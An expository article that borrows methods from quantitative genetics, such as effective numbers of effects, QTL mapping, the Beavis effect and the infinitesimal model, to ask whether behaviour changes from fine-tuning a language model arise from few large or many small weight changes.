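# Are Behaviour Changes from Fine-Tuning Carried by Few Large Effects or Many Small Ones?

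## What is being counted when a fine-tuned behaviour has few or many causes?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant, teach it a speciality such as programming, or make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning adjusts up to billions of numbers inside the model, and the resulting change in behaviour might come from a few large internal changes or a great many small ones. The difference matters to anyone who has to check a model before people rely on it. An auditor can hope to find and undo the changes behind an unwanted behaviour if there are only a handful, but searching for individual causes is a waste of time if there are millions, each too weak to notice.

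Geneticists have argued for more than a century about whether inherited traits come from a few large effects or many small ones. Faults in a single gene cause cystic fibrosis. Height, by contrast, is associated with many genetic differences. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent single-letter differences in DNA associated with height. The methods geneticists built to tell such cases apart also work surprisingly well for language models, though we need to be careful about what we are counting.

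### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so the final result is the original vector plus everything the layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025) describes the entire process as additive.

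The numbers inside a model are of two sorts. Weights are the entries of the matrices by which the blocks multiply their inputs. Training sets them, and from then on they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers that arise while the model processes a particular text, the residual stream among them, and they differ from one input to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly and the activations only as a consequence. For any one matrix, the weight update is simply the difference

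$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

where the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study and the tuned model is the one after it.

Developers usually fine-tune in stages, and *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026) gives a typical order. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests by raising the probability it gives to those answers. Preference training follows. In its most common simple form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has two answers to one request, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the point of comparison. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them (for example, by whether a mathematics answer is right or a program passes its tests), and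 training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Any of these can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict the form of the update to save memory. The developer freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update, $\Delta W = BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The training stages can change the weights by very different amounts. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public training data. The SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, and the DPO and RL updates were each under half a percent. These figures don't measure how much behaviour changed. A small update in the right place can change behaviour a lot, and a fairly large update in Altaf's own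 experiments, described below, only damaged the model.

### The genetic parallel

Suppose a geneticist has two strains of yeast that differ in some trait and wants to know which differences in their DNA are responsible. *The evolution of genetic architectures underlying quantitative traits* (Rajon and Plotkin, 2012) uses data from a study of this kind, in which Brem and colleagues bred 112 strains from two divergent parent lines and measured how active each gene was in each strain. Each offspring strain carries its own mixture of the parents' DNA. If the offspring with parent A's version of a locus (a place in the genome) consistently show a higher trait value than those with parent B's, then that locus or a close neighbour affects the trait.

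In the genetic analogy, the base and tuned models correspond to the two strains, and the weight update corresponds to the genetic difference between them. The trait is a behaviour score, such as the share of 200 harmful requests that a model refuses. An effect is the change in that score caused by one part of the update. The effect-size distribution is the list of effects and their sizes. Geneticists call this list, together with the interactions between loci, genetic architecture. They call a trait Mendelian when one or a few loci determine it, and polygenic when very many loci each contribute a little.

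One limit of the genetic method also applies to fine-tuning. A cross between two strains can reveal only loci at which the parents differ, and Rajon and Plotkin distinguish the loci that such a study detects from all the loci on which the trait depends. A weight update likewise contains the causes of a *change* in behaviour, which need not be the causes of the behaviour. For example, a tuned model that refuses to explain how to make a poison has to recognise that the request is about poison, and it probably does so using machinery that pretraining built and fine-tuning didn't change. Even if the update has few effects, the way the model produces refusals may still be complex.

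### The effective number of effects

Counting the parts with a non-zero effect is a poor way to decide whether a behaviour has few or many causes. *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a severe developmental disorder that is mostly caused by mutations in one or a few genes, while thousands of common variants slightly change the risk. A plain count might give 10,000 causes, which puts the disorder in the same class as schizophrenia, which really is caused mostly by thousands of small effects. The count also depends on sample size. For height, the largest study before that of Yengo and colleagues had up to 700,000 participants and reported 3,290 independent associations. Yengo and colleagues reported 12,111 because they had more participants.

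A better count discounts the small effects. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total that part $i$ contributes, with all the shares adding up to 1. The effective number of effects is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Take ten equal effects. Each share is 0.1, each squared share is 0.01, the squares sum to 0.1, and the effective number is 10. Now take ten effects of which one has a share of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The squares sum to $0.8281 + 9 \times 0.0001 = 0.829$, and the effective number is about 1.2. A plain count gives 10 both times. O'Connor and colleagues work through a case in between, with 100 variants. Four of them account for a sixth of the heritability each, the other 96 share the remaining third, and the effective number comes to about 9. (Their general formula has an additional factor of 3, so that effects drawn from a single bell curve count in full.)

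Squaring the shares is a choice. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, faced the same problem in ecology, where a forest may have many species but only a few common ones, and described a whole family of effective numbers:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0$ this is the plain count, with $q = 2$ it is the effective number above, and as $q$ grows it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. The case $q = 1$ is defined as a limit and uses Shannon's entropy. A larger $q$ puts more emphasis on the large effects. For the lopsided set of ten effects, the counts are 10, 1.65, 1.21 and 1.10 at $q = 0, 1, 2$ and $\infty$. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (Morrison, 2026) showed that four measures geneticists had recently proposed all belong to this family. Two studies that agree on every measured effect can therefore disagree about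 whether a behaviour has few causes or many if they use different values of $q$.

In genetics, the choice of measure may matter less than feared, because real traits tend to be far apart in polygenicity. O'Connor and Sella (2026), in *Principled measures and estimates of trait polygenicity*, estimated polygenicity for 36 human traits and found a lack of traits in the wide gap between the Mendelian and the highly polygenic. Fine-tuned behaviours may not show such a gap.

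Dividing a behaviour change into shares assumes that the effects have the same sign and that they add. If one part of an update raises a refusal score by 5 points and another lowers it by 4, their "shares" of the 1-point total are 5 and −4, and the formula gives a meaningless result. The usual remedy is to take shares of the absolute or squared effects, but the choice changes the result. For effects in the ratio 3 to 1, the formula gives 1.6 with absolute shares and 1.22 with squared shares. When the joint effect of two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects, which geneticists call epistasis, there is no unique way to divide the total. LoRA is an extreme case because the update $BA$ vanishes if either $A$ or $B$ is set to zero, so its effect can't be divided into a share for each matrix.

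### Ten of what?

So far "part" could have meant anything. Consider a small weight update:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All nine weights have changed, and the effective number of changed weights, weighted by squared size, is exactly 4. But counted in directions, the update has only one part. For an input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, the matrix computes the single number $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ and adds that multiple of the vector $(1, 2, 3)$ to the output. Such a matrix is called rank-one, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes pieces of this form as reading one direction of the activations and writing another.

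By contrast, an update with 1 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere changes only three weights but has three equally strong directions. The update that changes more weights therefore uses fewer directions, so which of the two is "more concentrated" depends on the unit being counted. Likewise, at full scale, the rank-8 adapter described earlier will normally change nearly all of the 16.8 million weights in its matrix, but it can have at most eight directions.

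These figures describe the size of the change but not its effect on behaviour. If every input to the model satisfies $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 = 0$, as $(1, 1, -1)$ does, the rank-one update above has no effect, even though it alters nine weights.

Researchers count causes in several different units, and the choice of unit limits how high the count can go. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the small models in Altaf's experiments, has half a billion weights. Altaf measured the updates to 168 of its matrices, seven in each of 24 layers, and each matrix splits into up to several hundred directions. Counting by layer gives an effective number of at most 24, however diffuse the change. Counting in activations may give 1 if a single steering vector (a fixed vector added to the residual stream) shifts the behaviour, even if every layer helps to produce that shift in the tuned model.

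There is little reason to think that the convenient divisions in a model's architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, match its working parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to spread over multiple layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat a network's parameters as one long vector with no obvious division into parts, and learn a division through training. Their method splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, possibly more than the matrix has rows or columns, and aims for only a few to matter on any given input. In the attention layers of a small model, the pieces typically spanned several heads.

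The number of learned features behind a behaviour also depends on the researcher's choices. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and researchers often treat each entry as one concept. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The larger dictionaries contained concepts that the smaller ones lacked, and also blends of concepts that the smaller ones kept separate. The paper illustrates blending with three colours and three shapes. A blue square takes two entries in a six-entry dictionary that lists colours and shapes separately, but one in a nine-entry dictionary that lists every combination.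 If fine-tuning made a model talk about blue squares, the number of features responsible would therefore be two or one, depending on the dictionary. A larger dictionary can also raise the count by splitting a concept, as when one entry for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three.

Genetics has a milder version of this problem. The 12,111 height variants lie in 7,209 separate stretches of DNA, so "how many loci?" has at least two defensible answers, and O'Connor and colleagues count several causal variants as one if people nearly always inherit them together. But geneticists all work with the same sequence of positions, so anyone can convert one count into the other. Researchers have no comparable shared reference for networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sensibly conclude that the choice of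 unit is itself a hypothesis, to be tested against evidence from finer and coarser levels. Anyone claiming that a behaviour change has few causes should name the unit being counted, and the claim is more credible if it still holds with a different unit.

### Concentrated, sufficient, necessary

People who say that a behaviour "comes down to" a small part of an update may mean any of three things. They may mean that the change is *concentrated*, with most of its total size or total effect in a few parts. They may mean that a small part $S$ is *sufficient*, so that adding $S$ alone to the base model produces the tuned model's behaviour. Or they may mean that $S$ is *necessary*, so that removing $S$ from the tuned model restores the base model's behaviour. If $B(W)$ is the behaviour score of a model with weights $W$, sufficiency means $B(W_{\text{base}} + S) \approx B(W_{\text{tuned}})$ and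 necessity means $B(W_{\text{tuned}} - S) \approx B(W_{\text{base}})$.

Effects often don't add, so a part's measured share of a behaviour change can depend on whether the part is added alone or removed. If effects did add, a part with a 0.91 share of the effect would produce 91% of the change when added alone, and removing it would take away 91%. The size of a weight change also doesn't indicate the size of its effect.

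Altaf's experiments show that even if an update is concentrated in a few directions, we cannot infer that those directions carry the behaviour. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solves 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and its official tuned version solves 64.5%. Altaf built a fake update with the same strengths in each matrix as the real one but pointing in random directions, so the two updates have the same size and match on any measure of how strength is spread over directions. The model with the fake update solved 5.8%. In another test, he trained one model with DPO on genuine preferences and a second on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped, which left no net preference to learn. The first favoured the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is chance level, yet the two updates were almost equally concentrated. These tests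 used one small model and a fairly weak preference, but they are enough to rule out that inference.

Sufficiency can mislead in a different way. Imagine an update with 1,000 parts that each push the model equally hard towards refusing, and a model that refuses once any 50 of them are in place. Any 50 parts are then sufficient. A researcher who restores 5% of the update and sees full refusal could report that refusal is located in that 5%, even though the effective number of parts is 1,000. No small part is necessary either, because the model still refuses after any 950 are removed. Restoring a different random 5% as a control would reveal the mistake.

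The same pattern occurs in brains. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on a region of the mouse brain that keeps a planned movement ready during a short delay. After the experimenters silenced the region in one hemisphere, activity there recovered quickly, but after they silenced it in both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan, so neither was necessary by itself, and an experimenter who silenced only one side would have badly underestimated the region's importance.

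Removal tests on language models have this problem too. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a model partly compensated for attention heads that had been switched off, to a degree that varied between inputs. A small drop in the score after removal may therefore mean that the part did little, or that something else took over. Removal can also exaggerate a part's importance. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, apparently because the sudden loss upsets other circuits downstream, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

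Bushnaq and colleagues respond to this problem with a more demanding test. For a given input, their method marks certain pieces of the weights as important, and those pieces must reproduce the model's output no matter which of the other pieces are fully or partly removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training an adversarial search looks for the ones that disrupt the output most. A result that holds only when *all* the other pieces are removed fails the test. So far they have applied the method to the full weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is much smaller than the models people fine-tune for practical use.

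## How does QTL mapping find large effects, and can it be run on a fine-tuned model?

Removing one part of a fine-tuned model shows the effect of that part with everything else unchanged, and that effect can differ if other parts change too. Geneticists reduce this problem by varying many loci at once. In a cross like the one that produced the 112 yeast strains, each offspring has a different mixture of the parents' DNA, so the estimated effect of a locus is an average over many genetic backgrounds. A locus that affects a measurable trait is called a quantitative trait locus (QTL), and the search for such loci is called QTL mapping.

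### From a cross to a LOD score

The idea goes back to the 1920s, but Lander and Botstein (1989), in *Mapping Mendelian Factors Underlying Quantitative Traits Using RFLP Linkage Maps*, worked out how to apply it to a whole genome. By then laboratories could read genetic markers, which are recognisable spots where the parents' DNA differs, at regular intervals along every chromosome. The researcher crosses strains A and B, breeds $N$ offspring, measures the trait in each one, and records which parent's version it has at each marker. Then, for one marker at a time, the researcher fits the line

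$$y_i = a + b\,g_i + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the trait value of offspring $i$, $g_i$ is 1 if that offspring has B's version and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the estimated effect, and $e_i$ is whatever the marker leaves unexplained. Let $\text{RSS}_1$ be the sum of the squared $e_i$, and $\text{RSS}_0$ the same sum when the researcher forces $b$ to be zero. The strength of the evidence for a locus is the LOD score:

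$$\text{LOD} = \frac{N}{2}\log_{10}\frac{\text{RSS}_0}{\text{RSS}_1}.$$

A LOD of 3 means the data are 1,000 times more probable under the best-fitting line with an effect than under the best-fitting line without one. The score grows in proportion to the number of offspring, so a locus that explains 5% of the variation in a trait has a LOD of about 11 with 1,000 offspring and about 1.1 with 100.

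Offspring inherit DNA in long blocks, so neighbouring positions are usually inherited together. Because of this linkage, a few hundred markers can cover a genome, since a marker with no function of its own still reveals a locus nearby. If recombination separates a marker from a locus in a fraction $\theta$ of the offspring, the effect measured at the marker is the true effect multiplied by $1 - 2\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$, a true effect of 1 is measured as 0.8. A single marker therefore isn't enough to distinguish a weak locus beside it from a strong one further away. Lander and Botstein's solution, interval mapping, uses the markers on both sides to estimate position and effect together, though two loci that are very close can still look like one. *The curse of the missing heritability* (Shen, 2013) notes that the large blocks in a cross make it easier to detect an effect but harder to identify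 its source.

The LOD cut-off has to be higher when a scan makes more tests. For a single test, a cut-off of 0.83 gives a false positive 5% of the time. A genome scan makes many tests, and Lander and Botstein calculate that for the tomato, which has 12 chromosomes, the same cut-off would produce at least one spurious locus in more than 90% of scans. They recommend 2.4 for the tomato and between 2 and 3 for most organisms. They also simulated 250 offspring with five loci whose effects ranged from 1.5 down to 0.5 times the random noise. Only the four largest passed the cut-off, and a chromosome with no locus reached a LOD of 1.5 by chance.

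Researchers can also find the cut-off by measuring how high the scores rise by chance. In *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross*, Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2012) did this by shuffling the trait values among the offspring 1,000 times, which destroys any real association.

### Weak studies report few loci and large effects

A strict cut-off also exaggerates the effects of the small loci that pass it, as William Beavis first described. Every estimated effect is the true effect plus some error. A locus with a large effect passes in most studies, but one with a small effect passes only when the error happens to push its estimate up. A study with too few offspring therefore misses most of the loci and exaggerates the effects of the rest, and both mistakes make the trait look more Mendelian than it is.

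King and Long (2017), in *The Beavis Effect in Next-Generation Mapping Panels in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured the size of the problem by simulating loci in two collections of fruit-fly lines. In one collection, a locus that explained 5% of the variance was detected in 1.3% of simulated studies with 100 lines, 48% of those with 500, and 93% of those with 878. Across both collections, the studies that detected such a locus overstated the variance it explained about sixfold with fewer than 100 lines, threefold with 200, and by a tenth with 1,000. Variance explained is proportional to the square of the effect, so a sixfold overstatement means the estimated effect is about 2.4 times too large. Of the loci found with 100 lines, 16% were found again in a second simulated study of the same size, compared with 90% of those found with 500. The bias is worse for still smaller loci, for which *Unveiling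 the Mysteries of Non-Mendelian Heredity in Plant Breeding* gives a detection rate as low as 3% and a tenfold overstatement with samples of about 100. Xu (2003) derived a formula for the bias that agreed with Beavis's simulations.

*More than Meets the Eye*, a study of jaw bones in cichlid fish that used only 49 offspring, warns readers not to trust its estimates of the number of loci or their effect sizes, but notes that small samples distort the estimated locations less.

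Real crosses show the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues bred 1,008 offspring from a laboratory yeast and a wine yeast and measured how well each grew under 46 conditions. They found 591 loci, with between 5 and 29 per trait and a median of 12. For growth with the drug E6-berbamine, the full sample gave 16 loci, which explained 78% of the additive heritability (the share of variation due to effects that sum). When they used only 100 of the offspring, they found two loci, which explained 21%. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* used a larger cross of 4,390 offspring and found a median of 42.5 loci per trait over 20 traits.

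In another case, the 112 yeast strains of Brem and colleagues, from which Rajon and Plotkin took their data, yielded an average of less than one locus affecting each gene's activity. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* studied 1,012 offspring of the same cross and found a median of six loci per gene, although the underlying genetics were the same.

The rise is steeper for human height. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three genome-wide studies had more than 50,000 participants altogether and found 54 loci, and a later one with more than 180,000 found 180. *Extensive impact of low-frequency variants on the phenotypic landscape at population-scale* reports close to 700 variants from more than 250,000 people. Later work found the 3,290 associations in up to 700,000 people, and Yengo and colleagues then found 12,111 variants in 5.4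 million. The units differ slightly between these studies, but not enough to matter. The growth should now slow, at least for people of European ancestry, because the 12,111 variants account for nearly all of the heritability due to common variants. These variants lie in segments that cover about 21% of the genome.

So when a small study finds two loci, the true number could be 16 or thousands. A small study can still provide some information about the overall distribution. Brem and Kruglyak had estimated indirectly from the 112 strains that at most 3% of genes have just one locus influencing their activity, and the share in the larger sample was 2.6%.

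### A cross between a base model and a tuned model

QTL mapping works on anything a researcher can recombine and score. Letort, Mahe and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Genetics and Functional-Structural Plant Growth Models*, ran it on a computer simulation of maize in which virtual chromosomes set twelve growth parameters. They located the virtual genes more accurately when they mapped the growth parameters than when they mapped end results such as cob weight.

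As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a base language model and a tuned one have 32 layers each. A researcher could build 400 hybrids, tossing a coin for each layer of each hybrid to decide whether it comes from the base or the tuned model. The researcher would then score each hybrid on the behaviour of interest and regress the score on the origin of all 32 layers, coded 0 for base and 1 for tuned. Each layer's coefficient is the average change in score from swapping in its tuned version.

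In some respects this is easier than breeding yeast. The coin tosses are independent, so there is no linkage between layers. The researcher already knows each hybrid's "genotype", having chosen it, so nearly all of the work is in the scoring. The researcher can also score the same hybrid repeatedly to measure the noise. The unit could be a single matrix instead of a layer, or even a single entry of the update that the researcher deletes at random, although which entries differ at all depends on rounding.

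Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 after the layers' effects are removed. Each layer comes from the tuned model in about 200 hybrids and from the base in the other 200, so the standard error of its effect is $\sqrt{1/200 + 1/200} = 0.1$. A LOD of 3 then requires an estimated effect of about 0.37. If the score is the refusal rate on 200 freshly drawn requests, and that rate is near 50%, sampling gives it a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A layer then has to shift the refusal rate by about 1.3 points to reach a LOD of 3.

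| True effect of a layer | Chance of reaching LOD 3 | Average reported effect when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.52 |

A layer with a true effect of 0.2 usually misses the cut-off, and when it passes, its reported effect is just over twice the true one. The last column barely changes over the first three rows because, near the cut-off, the reported effect depends mostly on the cut-off itself.

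Now suppose all 32 layers have a true effect of 0.2 each, so that the total behaviour change is 6.4, or about 23 points of refusal. The scan will find one or two layers on average, each with a reported effect of about 0.4. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that refusal sits in a single layer, such as layer 17. Scoring both parents exposes the error because it gives the total gap between them. A layer with an effect of 0.41 accounts for only 6% of a gap of 6.4, so most of the change must be elsewhere.

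A lower cut-off helps a little. With only 32 tests, a LOD cut-off of about 2.2 keeps the chance of any false positive near 5%, and a 0.2 effect then passes about 12% of the time. Detecting a 0.2 effect 90% of the time at LOD 3 takes around 2,500 hybrids.

If the aim is to know whether the causes are few or many, though, the researcher may not need to find them. Lander and Botstein revive an old formula by the geneticist Sewall Wright, which estimates the number of loci from the difference between the parents and the spread among the offspring. If many small effects make up the difference, a random half of them will nearly always add up to about half of it, and the offspring will all look alike. If one locus is responsible, the offspring will fall into two groups. For the hybrids, a layer with effect $b_i$ adds $b_i^2/4$ to the variance of the scores. With $D = \sum b_i$ as the gap between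 the parents and $\sigma_G^2$ as the variance that the layers cause, Wright's formula becomes

$$k = \frac{D^2}{4\sigma_G^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i b_i\right)^2}{\sum_i b_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i = b_i/D$ is the share of layer $i$. This is exactly the effective number of effects. In the evenly spread example $\sigma_G^2$ is 0.32 and $k$ is 32. If one layer carried the entire change, $\sigma_G^2$ would be 10.24 and $k$ would be 1. Provided that the researcher knows the noise well, 400 hybrids would put the first case at somewhere between 25 and 45 (one standard error either way), which is plenty to rule out a single layer. The same 400 hybrids were nearly useless for naming layers.

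Wright's formula assumes that all the effects have the same sign and are additive. Lander and Botstein warn that $k$ can seriously underestimate the number of loci when these assumptions fail. Effects of opposite sign shrink $D$ without shrinking the variance, and interactions between layers add variance.

### Layers that learned together

Interactions between layers are likely because, during fine-tuning, each layer adjusts to activations from the layers below, which are changing too. For example, layer 10 might learn to write a stronger "this request is harmful" signal into the residual stream, and layer 20 might learn to turn that signal into a refusal. Swapping in either tuned layer alone would not change the refusal score, but swapping in both would raise it by some amount $J$.

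A cross handles a pair like this fairly well. A quarter of the hybrids have both tuned layers, and the regression gives each layer an effect of $J/2$. Two-thirds of the variance that the pair causes appears as additive and one-third as interaction. In the yeast cross with 4,390 offspring, additive effects explained 43.7% of the variation in traits and interactions between pairs of loci explained 9.2%. A sum of separate effects therefore predicts the trait well, but the underlying biology could still contain many parts that work only in combination, because such parts can also produce mostly additive variance. These percentages are averages, and some interactions are much larger. In the earlier cross, a single interacting pair explained 14% of the genetic variance in growth on maltose.

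The method fails on longer chains. If a behaviour needs ten particular tuned layers at once, only one hybrid in 1,024 will show it, and the average effect of each layer is $J/512$. A scan of 400 hybrids would most likely find nothing, even though tuning produced a large and reliable change. One fix is to take each layer from the tuned model 90% of the time, so that about 35% of the hybrids have the whole chain. However, the base version of each layer then appears in only 40 hybrids, which raises the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.17.

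How serious this is probably depends on the size of the update. If the change in the weights is small enough, its effect on any smooth score is close to a sum of separate contributions, because interactions enter only at second order. The preference and RL updates that Altaf measured in OLMo 2 were each under half a percent of the size of the weights, so they are promising candidates for a cross. The SFT update, at nearly 10%, is less promising. But how small an update needs to be has to be tested, and a refusal rate can change abruptly at a threshold even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

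Some hybrids may break. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed random sets of layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that combines two kinds of attention, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. In the tests that removed six layers, perplexity was 204,370 in the one trial that removed the first layer and averaged 350 in the others. Perplexity rose far more, relative to its starting value, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer of similar size. Hybrids of a base and a tuned model should be damaged much less, because each layer is replaced with a similar one rather than deleted. Still, a few broken hybrids with scores this extreme would dominate a regression. A researcher should check that the hybrids can still write coherent text before interpreting their refusals.

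### What researchers have swapped so far

Nobody appears to have published a cross of this kind on a language model, though one may exist under another name. It would draw each layer at random from the base or the tuned version, then regress behaviour on the layers' origins. The closest experiments swap layers or activations more systematically.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on 250,000 recordings of five Chinese dialects. At some learning rates, the models' transcriptions collapsed within the first few updates and then recovered. To find which layers were responsible, the researchers built hybrids that joined pretrained layers 1 to $n$ to the fine-tuned layers above, and others with the reverse arrangement, for every $n$. Hybrids made near the worst of the collapse showed a strong mismatch between the two parts.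 By the tenth update, when the models were recovering, the mismatch was generally smaller. The depth at which it was worst differed between models and training steps, so no fixed group of layers was responsible.

This is evidence that layers from the same model can become incompatible after very little training, though the hybrids came from an unusually unstable stretch of training. The design is an imperfect substitute for a random cross because it measures each layer's effect in only two backgrounds, while a random cross would average over hundreds. Moving the cut from $n$ to $n+1$ changes one layer, but always with pretrained layers below and tuned layers above, or the reverse. If layers interact, the two methods can disagree.

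Layers with different origins work less well together. *Neural Lineage* (2024) assembled an image classifier from the layers of nine models that Google, Meta and OpenAI had released. Even after retraining on a standard set of small images, the classifier got 100% of the training images right but only 45% of new ones. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the nine models were much less closely related than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

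Activation patching changes a model's activations but not its weights. The researcher runs two models on the same text, replaces the second model's activations at one layer with the first's, and runs the rest of the second model from there. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and its instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 pairs of answers, each with one that people had preferred, and the score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Patching tuned activations into the base model raised the score, mostly in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak or redundant coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the gain from how far the two models' activations differed at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and Chaudhury concludes that preference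 alignment passes through a bottleneck in the middle of the model.

The result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that one layer carries the change. If the patch covers every token, copying the tuned model's activations at layer 8 into the base model brings in the combined effect of all the tuned layers up to that point. This is in effect the same hybrid as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, with tuned layers below the cut and base layers above. A jump at layer 8 could therefore depend on changes in any of the earlier layers.

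The single nonzero coefficient has a problem much like linkage. Activations at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and LASSO tends to keep one of a group of correlated predictors and drop the others. Chaudhury then tested how much of the patched signal was needed at layer 9, and patching there had a large effect even though that layer's coefficient was zero. The layer 8 coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so a bigger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. The analysis used 80 pairs from one small model, which is about the sample size at which yeast geneticists were finding two loci out of 16.

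## What does the infinitesimal model predict for a fine-tuned model?

The infinitesimal model is a theory that treats a trait as the sum of a very large number of very small effects. It predicts how much the offspring of two parents will differ from one another. The same calculation predicts how much the hybrids of a base and a tuned model should differ.

### Why offspring form a bell curve

In the 1870s Francis Galton grew sweet peas from seeds of different weights and found that the offspring of light seeds varied as much as those of heavy ones. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained such patterns in 1918 by supposing that a trait depends on many inherited factors. *The infinitesimal model* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2017) proved that this explanation holds under certain conditions.

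Suppose $M$ loci affect a trait, and each adds or subtracts $1/\sqrt{M}$. The variance of the trait is then 1 for any $M$. Each offspring inherits each locus from one parent or the other at random. As $M$ grows, the trait values within a family approach a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the average of the parents' values. The variance within the family depends on how closely the parents are related, but not on their trait values.

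The bell curve comes from the central limit theorem, which applies to almost any sum of many small independent terms. The constant variance is more surprising, because tall parents might be expected to have mostly "tall" versions of each locus and so little variety to pass on. Barton and colleagues show why they don't. If a parent's trait value is $k/\sqrt{M}$, the chance that it has the "plus" version of any given locus is

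$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{M}\right).$$

With 10,000 loci, a parent one standard deviation above the average has $k = 100$ and a 50.5% chance of having the plus version at any given locus, so its mixture of versions is almost the same as an average parent's. A parent at the extreme, with $k = M$, has the plus version at every locus, so two such parents have identical offspring.

The model fails for extreme trait values, when a few loci have large effects, or when the parents are so closely related that they differ at only a few loci. The error can build up over time, and the proof guarantees accuracy for on the order of $\sqrt{M}$ generations. Interactions between loci do less harm than one might expect, provided that no locus has too much influence, but some still break the model. For example, the square of a bell-curve trait does not follow a bell curve. *The infinitesimal model with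 dominance* (2022) extends the theory to interactions between the two copies of a gene that most animals carry, but these interactions have no counterpart in a language model.

Turelli (2017), in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, points out that geneticists use the name for three different claims. The first is that a trait has many small causes. The second, which Barton and colleagues proved, is that the offspring of known parents follow a bell curve. The third is that a whole population follows a bell curve even under selection, which has a rigorous justification only if the selection is very weak or has a special form. For a cross between a base and a tuned model, we need only the second claim. It doesn't matter that training shaped the tuned parent, because the coin tosses mix the two parents' parts afresh in every hybrid.

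### How selection moves a trait without moving any locus much

Small effects can still add up to a large change if they all go in the same direction. In the example with 10,000 loci, suppose selection raises the frequency of every plus version from 50% to 50.5%. The average trait value then rises by one standard deviation, although the change at each locus is too small to notice. In a simulation by Barton and colleagues with 1,000 loci, selection moved the average by 4.5 standard deviations over 100 generations. The genetic variance fell to 0.355 of its initial value, but it fell to 0.364 even without selection, because the population had only 100 members and lost variation by chance.

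*Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* (Hayward and Sella, 2022) analyses what happens when the optimal value of a trait suddenly changes. At first, selection makes gene versions that move the trait towards the new optimum slightly more common than those that move it away, and these small differences in frequency quickly shift the population's average. In a much longer second phase, selection keeps the average near the new optimum, and the differences in frequency make some versions slightly more likely to spread through the whole population. The relative contributions of large and moderate effects continue to change during this phase, even though the average barely changes.

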